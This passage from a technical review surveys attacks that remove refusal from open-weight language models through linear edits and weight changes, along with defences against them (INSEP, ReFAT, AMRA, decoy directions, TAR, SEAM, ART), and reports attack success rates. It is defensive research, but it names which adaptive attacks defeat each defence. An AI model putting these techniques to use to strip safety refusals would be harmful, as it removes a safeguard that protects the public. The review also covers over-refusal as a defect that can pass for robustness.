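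Coalson and Hong (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They trained models to refuse harmful requests while a projection deleted the refusal direction. In each round, they looked for the direction that refusal now depended on, deleted it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without any of them. After ten rounds, Llama-3 8B complied with 1% of harmful requests when they removed all ten directions. For a comparison model, they deleted only the newest direction in each round, so refusal could still rely on older ones. Removing all ten directions from that model raised compliance to 97%.

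The last five directions hardly appeared in the model's activations on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that by then the model was refusing through other mechanisms, perhaps nonlinear ones. If those mechanisms were nonlinear, a language model can learn to use the kind of information that nonlinear classifiers kept finding in the fairness experiments.

The training used 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones. Afterwards, the model still answered 92% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98%, so it had not learned to refuse everything. However, Coalson and Hong applied the projection only to harmful requests during training. The model could have learned to refuse whenever those directions were missing, and the 92% figure can't rule this out because it was measured without the projection.

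They were also strengthening a model that already refused, not repairing an edited one. Repair should be easier in one respect, because training could write the deleted direction back into the weights. Their projection prevented this.

None of these studies takes a model that no longer refuses because of a linear edit and measures what it takes to restore refusal. Examples can probably teach any capable model to refuse, even a base model with no safety training, so a good test would give the same examples to an edited chat model and to its base model. Comparing the two would show how much the edit had left that a defender could use. Testing both on harmless requests, and on kinds of harm missing from the examples, would show whether the new refusals depend on harmfulness information or only on the wording of the examples.

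## The case that refusal can be moved out of reach of linear edits

A developer can't count on anyone to repair an edited copy of an open-weight model, so lasting protection has to be in the weights at release. In fairness research, linear erasers repeatedly failed to remove nonlinear traces of gender, which suggests a way to build in that protection. If refusal depended on similar traces, a linear edit should fail to remove it too.

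Suppose a developer retrains the four-request toy model so that harmful requests sit at (0, −3) and (0, 3) instead of (4, −3) and (4, 3). Harmless requests stay at (0, −1) and (0, 1), and the model now refuses whenever the absolute value of the second coordinate is above 2. It refuses the same requests as before, but the harmful and harmless requests now have the same average, (0, 0). An attacker who subtracts one average from the other gets zero, which gives no direction to remove.

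Deleting the second coordinate would still remove refusal. Nonlinear encoding therefore hides the direction from an attacker who looks for it in averages, but gives no protection if the attacker finds it another way. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so a developer might be able to spread the signal over so many that deleting them all would ruin the model.

### An open question about training

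*LEACE* proposes applying erasure during training to produce a network that cannot use a protected attribute. It leaves open whether the network would instead learn to encode the attribute "in completely nonlinear ways". Such an encoding would defeat the purpose of erasure for fairness, but it is roughly what someone protecting refusal from linear edits wants.

The paper also conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. If so, an attacker probably can't delete all harmfulness information from a model and keep it useful. But the attacker only has to delete the information that refusal depends on, which may be much less.

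The conjecture rests partly on the possibility of encrypted information, but encryption would be less useful in an open-weight model. To refuse, the model would have to decrypt the information in a later layer, so the key would be in weights that anyone can download. Encryption could defeat an attacker who only probes activations, but someone who worked out how the later layers decode the signal could disable that step.

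### Why refusal needs harmfulness information

A developer can't solve the problem by making activations fully independent of harmfulness. *LEACE* points out that a model's output cannot contain more information about a concept than its hidden states do. Let h stand for the activations of all the tokens at one layer, and g(h) for the probability that the later layers turn them into a refusal. If h is independent of harmfulness, then

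average of g(h) over harmful requests = average of g(h) over harmless requests

so the model refuses both kinds equally often. It could refuse everything or nothing, but it could not refuse selectively.

Partial hiding is limited for the same reason. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, its refusals classify requests with 95% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. A classifier that can compute what the later layers compute can therefore reach at least that accuracy from the model's activations. A defender may be able to hide harmfulness from particular detection methods, such as comparing average activations, but not from all of them.

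### How INSEP trains a model

Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would measure, while the model goes on refusing one and answering the other. For each request, let p = h·r be the component of its final-token activation h along the mean-difference direction r. The method measures separability as

d = (average p for harmful − average p for harmless)² / (variance of p for harmful + variance of p for harmless)

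If harmful requests have components of 3 and 5 and harmless ones have −1 and 1, the averages are 4 apart and each variance is 1, so d = 16/2 = 8. Halving every activation leaves d at 8, so the model can't lower d just by shrinking its activations. It has to bring the averages closer together or spread out the components within each group.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at random.
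2. Select the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart.
3. Calculate r and d from the selected requests at every layer, and take the layer where d is largest.
4. Adjust a small set of added weights to reduce d there, while penalising changes in the model's behaviour.

The selection keeps training focused on the requests that still stand out. With so many dimensions, some direction would separate almost any small batch perfectly, so the method first fixes one axis, along which harmful requests lie furthest from the harmless average relative to their spread. It then sorts each class along that axis. The most separable group of 64 is always a run of neighbours in this order, because including a distant point adds more to the spread than to the gap. Each class has only 65 such groups, so the method can check all 4,225 pairs of groups instead of about 10³⁷ possible subsets per class.

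The complete training loss is

L = λ₁ d/d₀ + λ₂ R + λ₃ C + λ₄ P

where d₀ is the separability before training and the λs are weights. R is small when the model assigns high probability to the original model's refusals of harmful requests, and C does the same for its answers to harmless ones. P rewards refusal even after an answer has begun with an agreeable phrase. The method leaves out requests that the original model handled wrongly, so that training doesn't reinforce its mistakes.

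### Results on eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Four of their five attacks edit the weights. One removes the mean-difference direction, another applies the affine version of that edit, a third removes several local directions, and the fourth searches automatically for a good edit. The fifth forces the answer to begin with an agreeable phrase.

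A classifier scored how far each answer complied with a harmful request, from 0 to 1. Low scores can be misleading, because gibberish, evasion and blanket refusal all count as harmless. The researchers therefore also measured coherence, directness (whether the answer addresses the question) and over-refusal, and combined everything into one number:

composite = (1 − average harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of the original MMLU score kept

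Taking the lowest of the three behaviour scores prevents fluent text from making up for refusing harmless requests. The results for Qwen2.5 7B below include AMRA, a method from *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026). They also include ART, which trains a model to keep refusing after a removal and did best of the other six methods.

| Defence | Harm after mean-difference removal | Average harm over five attacks | Lowest behaviour score | Composite |
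|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.504 | 0.949 | 0.471 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.936 | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.351 | 0.942 | 0.607 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.527 | 0.416 |

AMRA had the lowest harm, but only about half of its answers addressed the question, and it kept about 85% of the original MMLU score. Its composite is therefore roughly 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.85 = 0.42, lower than with no defence. In one of the more extreme cases elsewhere in the grid, a defence reduced harm on Llama-3.2 1B to 0.003, but the defended model refused more than 85% of harmless requests.

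INSEP had the highest composite on all eight models, averaging 0.799 against 0.563 for the next best defence and 0.469 with no defence. When the researchers counted only the most damaging attack on each model, INSEP averaged 0.741 and the runner-up 0.403. The composite calls for some caution because INSEP's developers designed it, but INSEP also had the lowest harm averaged over all attacks and models, at 0.083. It did worst on Mistral 7B, where harm after mean-difference removal was still 0.318, down from 0.720. On Phi-4 it raised over-refusal from about 10% to 22%.

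Reducing separability accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate set of runs on Qwen2.5 7B, the full method had a composite score of 0.878. Without the separability term, and with requests and layers picked at random, it scored 0.692, which was still higher than any of the six competing methods at their default settings. So training on refusals, ordinary answers and agreeable openings helped a good deal by itself. The separability term mattered most against mean-difference removal, where harm was 0.430 without it and 0.052 with it. With that term kept, picking requests and layers at random lowered the composite score only slightly, to 0.856.

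### What refusal depends on after INSEP

Linear classifiers can still detect harmfulness after INSEP training. In Llama-3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues found that training reduced the squared distance between the class averages from 5.06 to 0.05. Along the mean-difference direction, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance. But it was still 0.999 along another direction, chosen to account for the data's variance in every direction.

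This is compatible with the theorem that linear guardedness requires the class averages to be exactly equal. A gap of 0.2 between averages hardly matters along a direction where each class has a standard deviation of 1, but it puts the classes five standard deviations apart where the standard deviation is 0.04. INSEP leaves such small differences, so it hasn't produced the completely nonlinear encoding that *LEACE* asks about.

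The researchers then removed the better-separating direction to see whether refusal depended on it.

| Model | Harm after removing the mean-difference direction | Harm after removing the better-separating direction |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.540 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | 0.032 | 0.036 |

In the defended model, a linear classifier can still identify harmful requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction it uses doesn't stop the model from refusing them. Brugere and colleagues think this direction reflects the content of a request, because it already separates harmful from harmless requests at the model's first layer, before any refusal processing.

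These results don't show what refusal depends on instead. It could be something nonlinear, or several linear directions that no single projection removes. The attack that removes several local directions was the most effective against INSEP on four of the eight models. This fits the second explanation, though the attack's average harm was only 0.113.

### What the tests of INSEP leave out

Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. In their main tests, the attacker's prompts came largely from the same sources as INSEP's training data, which favours the defence. When they used prompts from a separate collection on Llama-3.2 1B, mean-difference removal still produced harm of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 in the undefended model.

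INSEP reduces separability along one direction at a time, but other researchers have found several directions that affect refusal, including directions for the different kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues studied. Repeating INSEP on new batches may deal with these directions one after another. Brugere and colleagues think reducing separability along several directions at once would be better, but they have not tried it. They also expect attackers to develop weight edits based on nonlinear estimates of refusal.

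INSEP trains only on activations at the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could choose among the last five tokens, the most damaging attack on Llama-3.2 1B reached harm of 0.328. Training INSEP on all five tokens reduced this to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps.

The researchers left harmful fine-tuning, where an attacker retrains the model on harmful examples, out of the main comparison. A small test on Llama-3.2 1B suggests that INSEP offers almost no protection against it. After brief retraining, harm was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without, and none of the other defences did much better. An attacker who is willing to train the model doesn't need to know where refusal sits in the activations.

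### Refusal aliases

Truong's method, AMRA, changes the refusal signal without any further training. It edits the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that a random vector, the alias, replaces the refusal direction. In the simplest version, if x is what a layer would have written, r is a unit vector for the refusal direction and a is the alias, the layer now writes

x' = x − (x·r)r + (x·r)a

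This is the attacker's projection plus a term that restores the deleted component along a. The method then adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they respond to the alias roughly as they used to respond to r.

The change is linear, so someone who compares the averages again can still detect harmfulness. In the toy model, take r = (1, 0) and a = (0, 2). The harmful requests move from (4, −3) and (4, 3) to (0, 5) and (0, 11), while the harmless ones don't move. The averages now differ by (0, 8), which points along the alias. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) found that rotating refusal onto another linear direction failed for this reason, and 68% of attacks succeeded once the attacker remeasured the direction. AMRA may do better because it edits many layers. If each layer has its own alias, a direction measured at one won't match the signal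 at another.

Truong applied the defence, measured the direction again, and then removed that direction. A higher refusal score in the table means the model is more inclined to refuse.

| Model | Refusal score after removal, without → with AMRA | MMLU, without → with AMRA | School mathematics, without → with AMRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5.69 → 7.85 | 69.1% → 68.8% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −16.01 → −1.31 | 74.1% → 69.3% | 56.2% → 33.6% |

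Gemma's refusal score improved greatly but stayed negative, and the model lost two fifths of its accuracy on school mathematics. Truong attributes this loss to the stronger edit that an automatic search selected for Gemma, which replaced four directions per matrix instead of one. Llama's performance fell only slightly, but Truong's attack on it was probably much weaker than Arditi and colleagues'. The undefended model still had a clearly positive refusal score after Truong's attack, whereas Arditi and colleagues' edit had removed almost all of its stock refusals.

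Brugere and colleagues got worse results with AMRA, which they had to rebuild from the paper because no code was available. At its default settings, it had the lowest average composite of the seven defences. Those settings came from Truong's work on two other models, which put AMRA at a disadvantage. After a search over 100 configurations on Qwen2.5 7B, the best version scored 0.743 and kept harm below 0.03 under every attack, but it still refused about 16% of harmless requests and lost eight points on MMLU. AMRA therefore needs careful tuning for each model, and even then it seems to have worse side effects than INSEP.

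### Refusals that begin in many ways

A developer could also change the refusals that a model learns from. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets argues that refusal collapses towards one direction partly because so many training refusals begin with the same word. Training a model to begin with a given word pushes its final activations towards the vector that represents that word in the output layer. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for every harmful request in much the same direction.

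The paper measures this concentration with the stable rank of a collection of vectors. It divides the total squared size of the collection by the part that lies along its single strongest direction. A value of 1 means that all the vectors lie on one line. For the opening words themselves, the paper proves that

stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common opening word)

Eight equally common openings give a stable rank of 8. But if half of all refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is only 2, no matter how varied the other openings are. A developer therefore has to balance the openings as well as add new ones.

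The formula describes the training targets, but their variety might not reach the middle layers, where the refusal direction has the most effect. Labunets tested this by training OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions it had previously answered. Each version learned refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. Labunets compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Those trained on more openings had a higher stable rank in the middle and later layers, and removing the mean-difference direction generally reduced their refusals less. The largest fall in refusal rate from removing the direction, at any point in training, was 0.55 with eight openings and 0.375 with 16.

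A fall of 0.375 still means many lost refusals, and Labunets thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence. The evidence comes from one small model and a handful of harmless questions. The test also removed only one direction. Varied openings probably work by spreading refusal over several linear directions, so an attacker who removed several might undo much of the benefit.

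## Does the protection hold against an attacker who adapts?

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary trained alongside the encoder failed to recover race, but a new classifier trained afterwards still recovered it. Someone who downloads a protected chat model has the same advantage as that new classifier, because the defence can no longer change and the attacker can study it. Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against such an attacker. Other researchers have tested a simpler related defence and several rival ones this way, and they usually found refusal much easier to remove than the first tests had suggested.

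### Training the averages towards each other

Linear erasure works by making class averages equal, so a developer might train a model towards equal averages before releasing it. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model. They fine-tuned it on its own answers to 566 harmful and 566 harmless requests, with up to three added penalties:

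- Mean matching penalises the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at each layer.
- Covariance matching penalises differences in how the two classes spread out around their averages.
- Distillation penalises changes in the probabilities that the original model gives to the first token of its answer.

The attack removes the mean-difference direction, recomputes the averages in the edited model, removes the new difference, and repeats this for up to 20 directions. At every step, the researchers measured refusal on 500 new harmful and 500 new harmless requests. They counted refusal as suppressed once the entire 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate on harmful requests was below 30%. In the main test, the attacker could use directions only from the first 80% of the layers, the same restriction as in Arditi and colleagues' code.

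| Training | Harmful requests refused before the attack | Harmless requests refused before the attack | Directions needed to suppress refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 7.8% | 4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.6% | 6.2% | 5 |
| Distillation | 97.8% | 3.6% | 5 |
| Mean matching and distillation | 95.2% | 3.6% | 11 |
| Covariance matching and distillation | 96.4% | 2.8% | 4 |
| All three penalties | 95.6% | 5.6% | 8 |
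| Mean matching | 92.6% | 13.8% | More than 20 |
| Covariance matching | 99.8% | 16.6% | 17 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 93.0% | 52.8% | 11 |

Mean matching with distillation looks like an improvement. The attacker had to remove nearly three times as many directions, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before. With fine-tuning or distillation alone, the attacker had to remove only one more direction, so most of the gain came from mean matching.

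The training did not hide harmfulness. In every version of the model, the best linear probe still identified harmful requests with about 99% accuracy. The penalty brings the averages closer but does not make them equal, and a small remaining difference can be enough for a probe, as it was with INSEP.

### When the attacker searches every layer

Merchan and colleagues then let the attacker take directions from all 16 layers. "Defended" in the table means mean matching with distillation.

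| Model | Layers searched | Directions until observed refusal fell below 30% | Directions until the whole interval fell below 30% | Average gap between harmful and harmless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | First 80% | 3 | 4 | 16.4 points |
| Defended | First 80% | 11 | 11 | 24.7 points |
| Untouched | All | 2 | Not within 20 | 22.9 points |
| Defended | All | 3 | 3 | 5.6 points |

By the researchers' main criterion, the defended model was now easier to attack than the untouched one. Three directions were enough to suppress refusal in the defended model, while 20 were not enough in the untouched one. The second and third directions came from the last two layers, which the restricted search had skipped, so training had apparently moved much of the refusal signal there.

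The reversal is less clear by the observed refusal rate, which fell below 30% after two directions in the untouched model and three in the defended one. In the untouched model, refusal didn't fall steadily as the attack continued, and the confidence interval never fell entirely below 30%. A wider search can do worse because the attack greedily picks the best-looking direction at each step, and an early choice can lead to poor ones later. But an attacker can run both searches and keep the better result. By the main criterion, this attacker needs four directions for the untouched model and three for the defended one, so the defended model's advantage of seven directions disappears.

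A second attack, which didn't use averages, optimised a set of directions against each finished model to suppress refusal while changing harmless answers as little as possible.

| Directions removed together | Harmful requests refused, untouched | Harmful requests refused, defended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 22.2% |
| 8 | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| 16 | 26.8% | 17.6% |

Neither model does consistently better. If an attacker tried all four sizes and kept the best, the untouched model would still refuse 16.0% of harmful requests and the defended one 17.6%, which is not a meaningful difference.

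The method also failed to transfer to Qwen2.5 1.5B, where suppressing refusal required removing one direction from the defended model and two from the untouched model. The researchers trained each version only once, so a difference of one direction may be due to chance. They also point out that removing even 20 directions takes very little computing time, so a higher count is better evidence of how a model stores refusal than of how safe it is.

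### Why matching covariances did not help

At four directions, covariance matching with distillation left the model exactly as easy to attack as before. This isn't surprising, because the attack measures class averages, which can stay far apart even when the two classes have identical covariances.

Adding covariance matching to the best version cut the number of directions from 11 to 8 but raised the average gap between refusal of harmful and harmless requests from 24.7 to 32.9 points. The number of directions also depended on which tokens the researchers averaged over when computing the penalties. Averaging over the user's message gave 9 directions, and averaging over the whole prompt gave 4.

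The penalty used poor estimates of the covariances. Each class's estimate came from only eight requests, and eight points can vary around their average in at most seven directions, while this model's activations have about 2,000 dimensions. Even perfectly matched covariances would leave higher-order differences between the classes.

A smaller experiment, with three training runs per version, supports the same conclusion. Merchan and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model, with the same penalties applied to positive and negative film reviews. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying sentiment from the last layer was 84.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 83.9% after covariance matching, 79.7% after mean matching and 79.6% after both.

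### When over-refusal looks like robustness

Mean matching without distillation has the best result in the first table, since an attack using 20 directions did not suppress refusal. But that model refused 13.8% of harmless requests before any attack, almost twice the original model's rate.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along some direction is above 5, and every request, harmful or harmless, has an activation of 10. The averages for harmful and harmless requests are then equal along that direction, so an attack based on the difference between them can't find it. The model still refuses harmful requests after the attack, so it looks very robust on a chart of how often it refuses them. But it also refuses every harmless request, which the chart doesn't show.

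The version with distillation has the same problem. Merchan and colleagues tested the directions they had already found on requests from other collections. After four removals, the defended model still refused 31.2% of harmful requests, compared with 5.2% for the untouched model. But it also refused 26.6% of harmless requests, compared with 2.0% for the untouched model. The defended model therefore refused harmful requests only 4.6 points more often than harmless ones, and the untouched model 3.2 points more often, so most of the defended model's surviving refusal was refusal of requests in general.

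### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) makes the attack part of the training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, remove the mean-difference direction from a model's activations on a random share of harmful examples and train it to refuse anyway. If *p* is that share, h the activations and r the part that the method removes, the loss is

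L = −p log P(refusal | h − r) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | h) − log P(helpful answer | h)

with the first two terms averaged over harmful requests and the last over harmless ones. The direction moves as the weights change, so the method measures it again every few steps. This takes only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas older adversarial training has to search for a damaging change at every step.

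The researchers then removed the direction from the finished models. Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of harmful requests, compared with 53.3% without ReFAT, and Gemma 7B did so for 18.8%, compared with 92.8%. Llama answered as many harmless requests as before. But ReFAT trains against this same attack, so these results resemble an encoder's score against the adversary it was trained with.

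Merchan and colleagues also found ReFAT fairly strong. Their restricted attack needed 9 directions after one pass through the training data and 12 after three. Under the optimised attack, the one-pass version always refused at least 40.8% of harmful requests, by far the best result of the three models they tested this way. ReFAT trains the model to refuse while a direction is missing, which probably helps. The one-pass version also refused 23.8% of harmless requests before any attack, so some of its strength is likely to be over-refusal.

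Distillation can fix that. In a separate set of shorter runs, the model trained with ReFAT and distillation refused only 1.6% of harmless requests, and still refused 77.6% of harmful ones after one direction was removed. However, its MMLU score fell from 45.9% to 42.2%.

In Brugere and colleagues' comparison, ReFAT's composite score averaged 0.391 over eight models, compared with 0.469 for the undefended models, and ReFAT scored lower than no defence on five of the eight. Over-refusal can't explain this, since on Qwen2.5 7B the ReFAT model refused only about 4% of harmless requests and was more harmful under most of the attacks.

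| Attack on Qwen2.5 7B | Average harm, undefended | Average harm, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the mean-difference direction | 0.801 | 0.734 |
| The affine version of that edit | 0.576 | 0.769 |
| Removing several local directions | 0.197 | 0.604 |
| Automated search for an edit | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Forcing an agreeable opening | 0.101 | 0.528 |

ReFAT helped slightly against the attack it trains on but not against the others, and it made the model much more vulnerable to some of them. The cause of this added vulnerability is unclear. Fine-tuning may have weakened safeguards unrelated to the refusal direction, and Brugere and colleagues used ReFAT's published settings, which Yu and colleagues had chosen for other models. The composite also covers five attacks, whereas Merchan and colleagues test only projection, the attack used in ReFAT's training.

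Results from Muhamed and colleagues on Llama-3 8B fit both studies. ReFAT cut the success rate of a standard removal from 85.1% to 4.4%, but the model refused about 40% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. ReFAT made almost no difference against an automated search for weight edits, which succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model. ReFAT most likely teaches a model to withstand one kind of removal, and how well it protects against other kinds probably depends on the model and the training settings.

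### Hiding refusal behind a decoy

Muhamed and colleagues' own defence, decoy direction optimisation, dates from September 2026 and leaves the original refusal mechanism alone. It takes over a few little-used MLP units, so that they measure how far an activation extends along the refusal direction and write a much larger signal along a perpendicular one. If *a* is the measured component, each unit adds

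s · βa²σ(βa) · u

where u is the decoy direction, s and β set its strength, and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Harmful requests have large positive components, so they get a large decoy, while requests with negative components get very little.

Suppose the real difference between the class averages is 4 along the refusal direction and the decoy adds 40 along u. The attacker measures a difference of (4, 40), which has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the refusal direction. If a later layer writes a new refusal signal of (4, 0), projecting out the measured direction leaves 3.96 of the 4 along the refusal direction.

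This works only for signals that appear without the decoy. If an activation contains both, projecting out the measured difference makes the class averages equal in every direction, so this removes the 4 along with the 40. That may be why Muhamed and colleagues place the decoys at or before the layers that cause refusal.

Against a standard removal, the defence cut attack success from 85.1% to 1.8% on Llama-3 8B and kept it below 10% in all six model families tested. But once attackers have removed the decoy, they can measure again and find the real signal. The table compares the method with three trained defences on Llama-3 8B. Two of these, Circuit Breakers and RepBend, reshape the activations that harmful requests produce.

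| Defence | Attack success, standard removal | Worst case over eight rounds of re-estimation | Automated search for weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% |

The decoy figure in the middle column is for a version with eight groups of decoys, and the researchers scored that column with one automated judge instead of three. Every defence stopped at least 95% of standard attacks, but re-estimation defeated each of them more than half the time. RepBend resisted the automated search almost completely, so resistance to one adaptive attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

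Some protection remained, since re-estimation still failed on about a third of harmful requests with the decoys in place. The attack also lowered the model's conversation quality score from 7.4 to 5.8 out of 10.

Dividing a fixed total strength among more decoys makes each one weaker. If the decoys have a total strength B and the attacker removes *k* directions, the weakest of the *k* strongest decoys can have a strength of at most B/√k. A total strength of 40 therefore allows one decoy of 40 or four of 20. When the researchers increased the number of decoy groups from one to four, attacks that removed one direction succeeded more often (27% instead of 10%), while attacks that removed 16 succeeded less often (2% instead of 5%). The best number of decoys therefore depends on how many directions the attacker will remove, which the developer has to guess.

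### Defences that rehearse a different attack

Some defences instead prepare the model for an attacker who retrains it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two of these defences, TAR and SEAM, against linear edits. TAR simulates harmful retraining during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that retraining on harmful examples damages the model's general abilities.

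Neither SEAM nor TAR was designed for an attacker who skips retraining. On one benchmark, removing a direction from Llama 3.1 8B raised attack success from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. On another, attack success reached 96% with SEAM and 62% with TAR. The scoring favours the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of many edits worked. TAR held up better, but the model trained with it scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, which is a large loss for partial protection.

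Kuo and colleagues responded with ART, which simulates the removal of a direction during training. In a separate experiment on the same model, ART alone cut the success rate of linear edits from 99% to 65%, but retraining succeeded 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rate to 67% for linear edits and 43% for retraining. Under attack, every combination still refused far less often than an unattacked model.

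As in the fairness experiments, the defences worked best against the attack used in training. The refusal results are somewhat better for the defender, because several defences were still partly effective against other attacks. But a developer who reports results only for the attack used in training will still overestimate the protection.

### What a guarantee would have to state

Failed attacks can't establish a guarantee, because the next search may succeed. A guarantee needs a proof that covers a whole class of attackers, and it has to specify three things:

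- **The attackers.** The class might be everyone who removes at most 20 directions from the activations. It can't be everyone with access to the weights, since they could replace the weights entirely.
- **The bound.** After any attack in the class, the model must still refuse at least some stated share of harmful requests.
- **The utility condition.** The released model must answer nearly all harmless requests and keep its abilities. Otherwise a model that always refuses would qualify.

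Attackers need a useful model, which can also narrow the class of attacks a defense must withstand. An edit that makes a model produce gibberish stops it from refusing, but a defender needn't count that as a failure.

Fairness research has results of roughly this form, such as the theorem in *LEACE* for linear predictors and Jovanović and colleagues' certificate for all classifiers.

There is no comparable proof for INSEP, ReFAT, ART or mean matching, which are supported only by experiments. Brugere and colleagues say explicitly that they have not proved INSEP can stop every attacker. Merchan and colleagues took the idea of mean matching from the theorem in *LEACE*, but that theorem limits what a predictor can learn, not what an edit can do to a model's behaviour.

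Decoy direction optimisation does come with theorems. For an attacker who removes one direction, they limit its overlap with the refusal direction to

(refusal part of the measured difference) / (length of the measured difference)

which is 4/40.2, or about 0.1, in the example above. This holds for a single, fixed measurement, and Muhamed and colleagues state that it guarantees nothing once the attacker measures again. It also bounds an angle and not a refusal rate. As the example showed, a direction with a small overlap can still take the whole refusal signal with it when the decoy is present.

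The closest thing to a complete guarantee concerns retraining. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, greatly increase how strongly some weight matrices stretch their inputs and add layers that cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay the same, but the training loss now curves so sharply that only tiny training steps are stable. For a smooth, convex loss, the standard bound on the number of steps for the best method that uses only slopes is

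√(2LD²/ε) − 1

where L measures the sharpest curvature, D is the distance to the solution and ε is the error that the attacker will accept. Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a large enough multiplier made retraining break the model at every step size the researchers tried, while the released model's MMLU score changed by less than a point.

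This result applies to attackers who train the released weights with standard methods, and it has both a bound and a utility condition. But Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. If the largest stretch is M, the attacker can reduce it to the *k*-th root of M by making the model at most *k* times larger, so doubling the model's size reduces a stretch of 10,000 to 100. They show that the same limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. The method was also not designed to stop linear edits, and there is little reason to expect it to, since it leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

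## Does removing refusal cost the model its abilities?

A linear edit is useful to an attacker only if the edited model still works. If projecting out the refusal direction also ruined the model's ability to do chemistry or write code, a developer could worry less about how easily the edit stops refusals. In fairness research, erasing gender or race does tend to lower accuracy on the main task.

Erasing an attribute can reduce a model's accuracy for two reasons. If the attribute helps predict the right answer, even a perfect eraser may have to reduce accuracy. An eraser can also do damage because the model stores the attribute and the task in overlapping directions, and this part of the loss depends on the model and the eraser.

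### A minimum cost when base rates differ

Call the share of a group for whom the correct answer is "yes" the group's base rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a representation is independent of the group, any classifier that uses it satisfies

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|

Independence requires the classifier to answer yes equally often in both groups. Suppose the base rates are 0.7 in A and 0.2 in B, and the classifier answers yes for a share q of each group. It is wrong about at least |0.7 − q| of A and |q − 0.2| of B. These add up to at least 0.5 for any q, so at least one group has an error rate of 25% or more. If both base rates are 0.7, the lower bound on the total is zero when q is 0.7, and the theorem no longer rules out a classifier that is right about everyone.

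Partial erasure lowers the minimum. If the classifier answers yes 60% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B, the minimum falls by the difference of 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on 1994 US census data, predicting who earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did, so with a gender-independent representation, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.197. An ordinary network's error rates added up to 0.275, and its rates of predicting a high income differed by 0.189 between men and women. Training against an adversary cut that difference to 0.032 and raised the summed error only to 0.295. A much stronger adversary caused most of the total rise in error, bringing the sum to 0.360, but cut the difference only to 0.028. All these sums are above the theoretical minimum, so the theorem doesn't explain why they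 rose.

### What counts as the task for refusal

For refusal, the attribute is harmfulness and the task is any ability the attacker wants to keep. Suppose the task is to recognise whether a request is about chemistry, and 70% of harmful requests but only 20% of harmless ones are about chemistry. If an attacker made the model's activations fully independent of harmfulness, its error rates on harmful and harmless requests would add up to at least 0.5. For a task such as checking a sum, the right answer is probably "yes" about equally often in harmful and harmless requests, so this minimum would be close to zero.

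The analogy is imperfect because the bound barely constrains a linear edit, which comes nowhere near full independence. An attacker who only wants the model to stop refusing also doesn't need full independence.

The bound also doesn't determine which group the errors occur in. In the chemistry example, a model could be right about every harmless request and wrong about half of the harmful ones. Standard tests of ability consist almost entirely of harmless questions, so they would miss this loss, even though it would matter most to an attacker.

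### When a linear edit must damage a linear task signal

He and colleagues prove a related result that does apply to linear erasure. If the task and the attribute are associated, an erased representation can't have all three of these properties:

- It linearly guards the attribute over the whole population.
- It linearly guards the attribute within each task class.
- It keeps a linear signal for the task.

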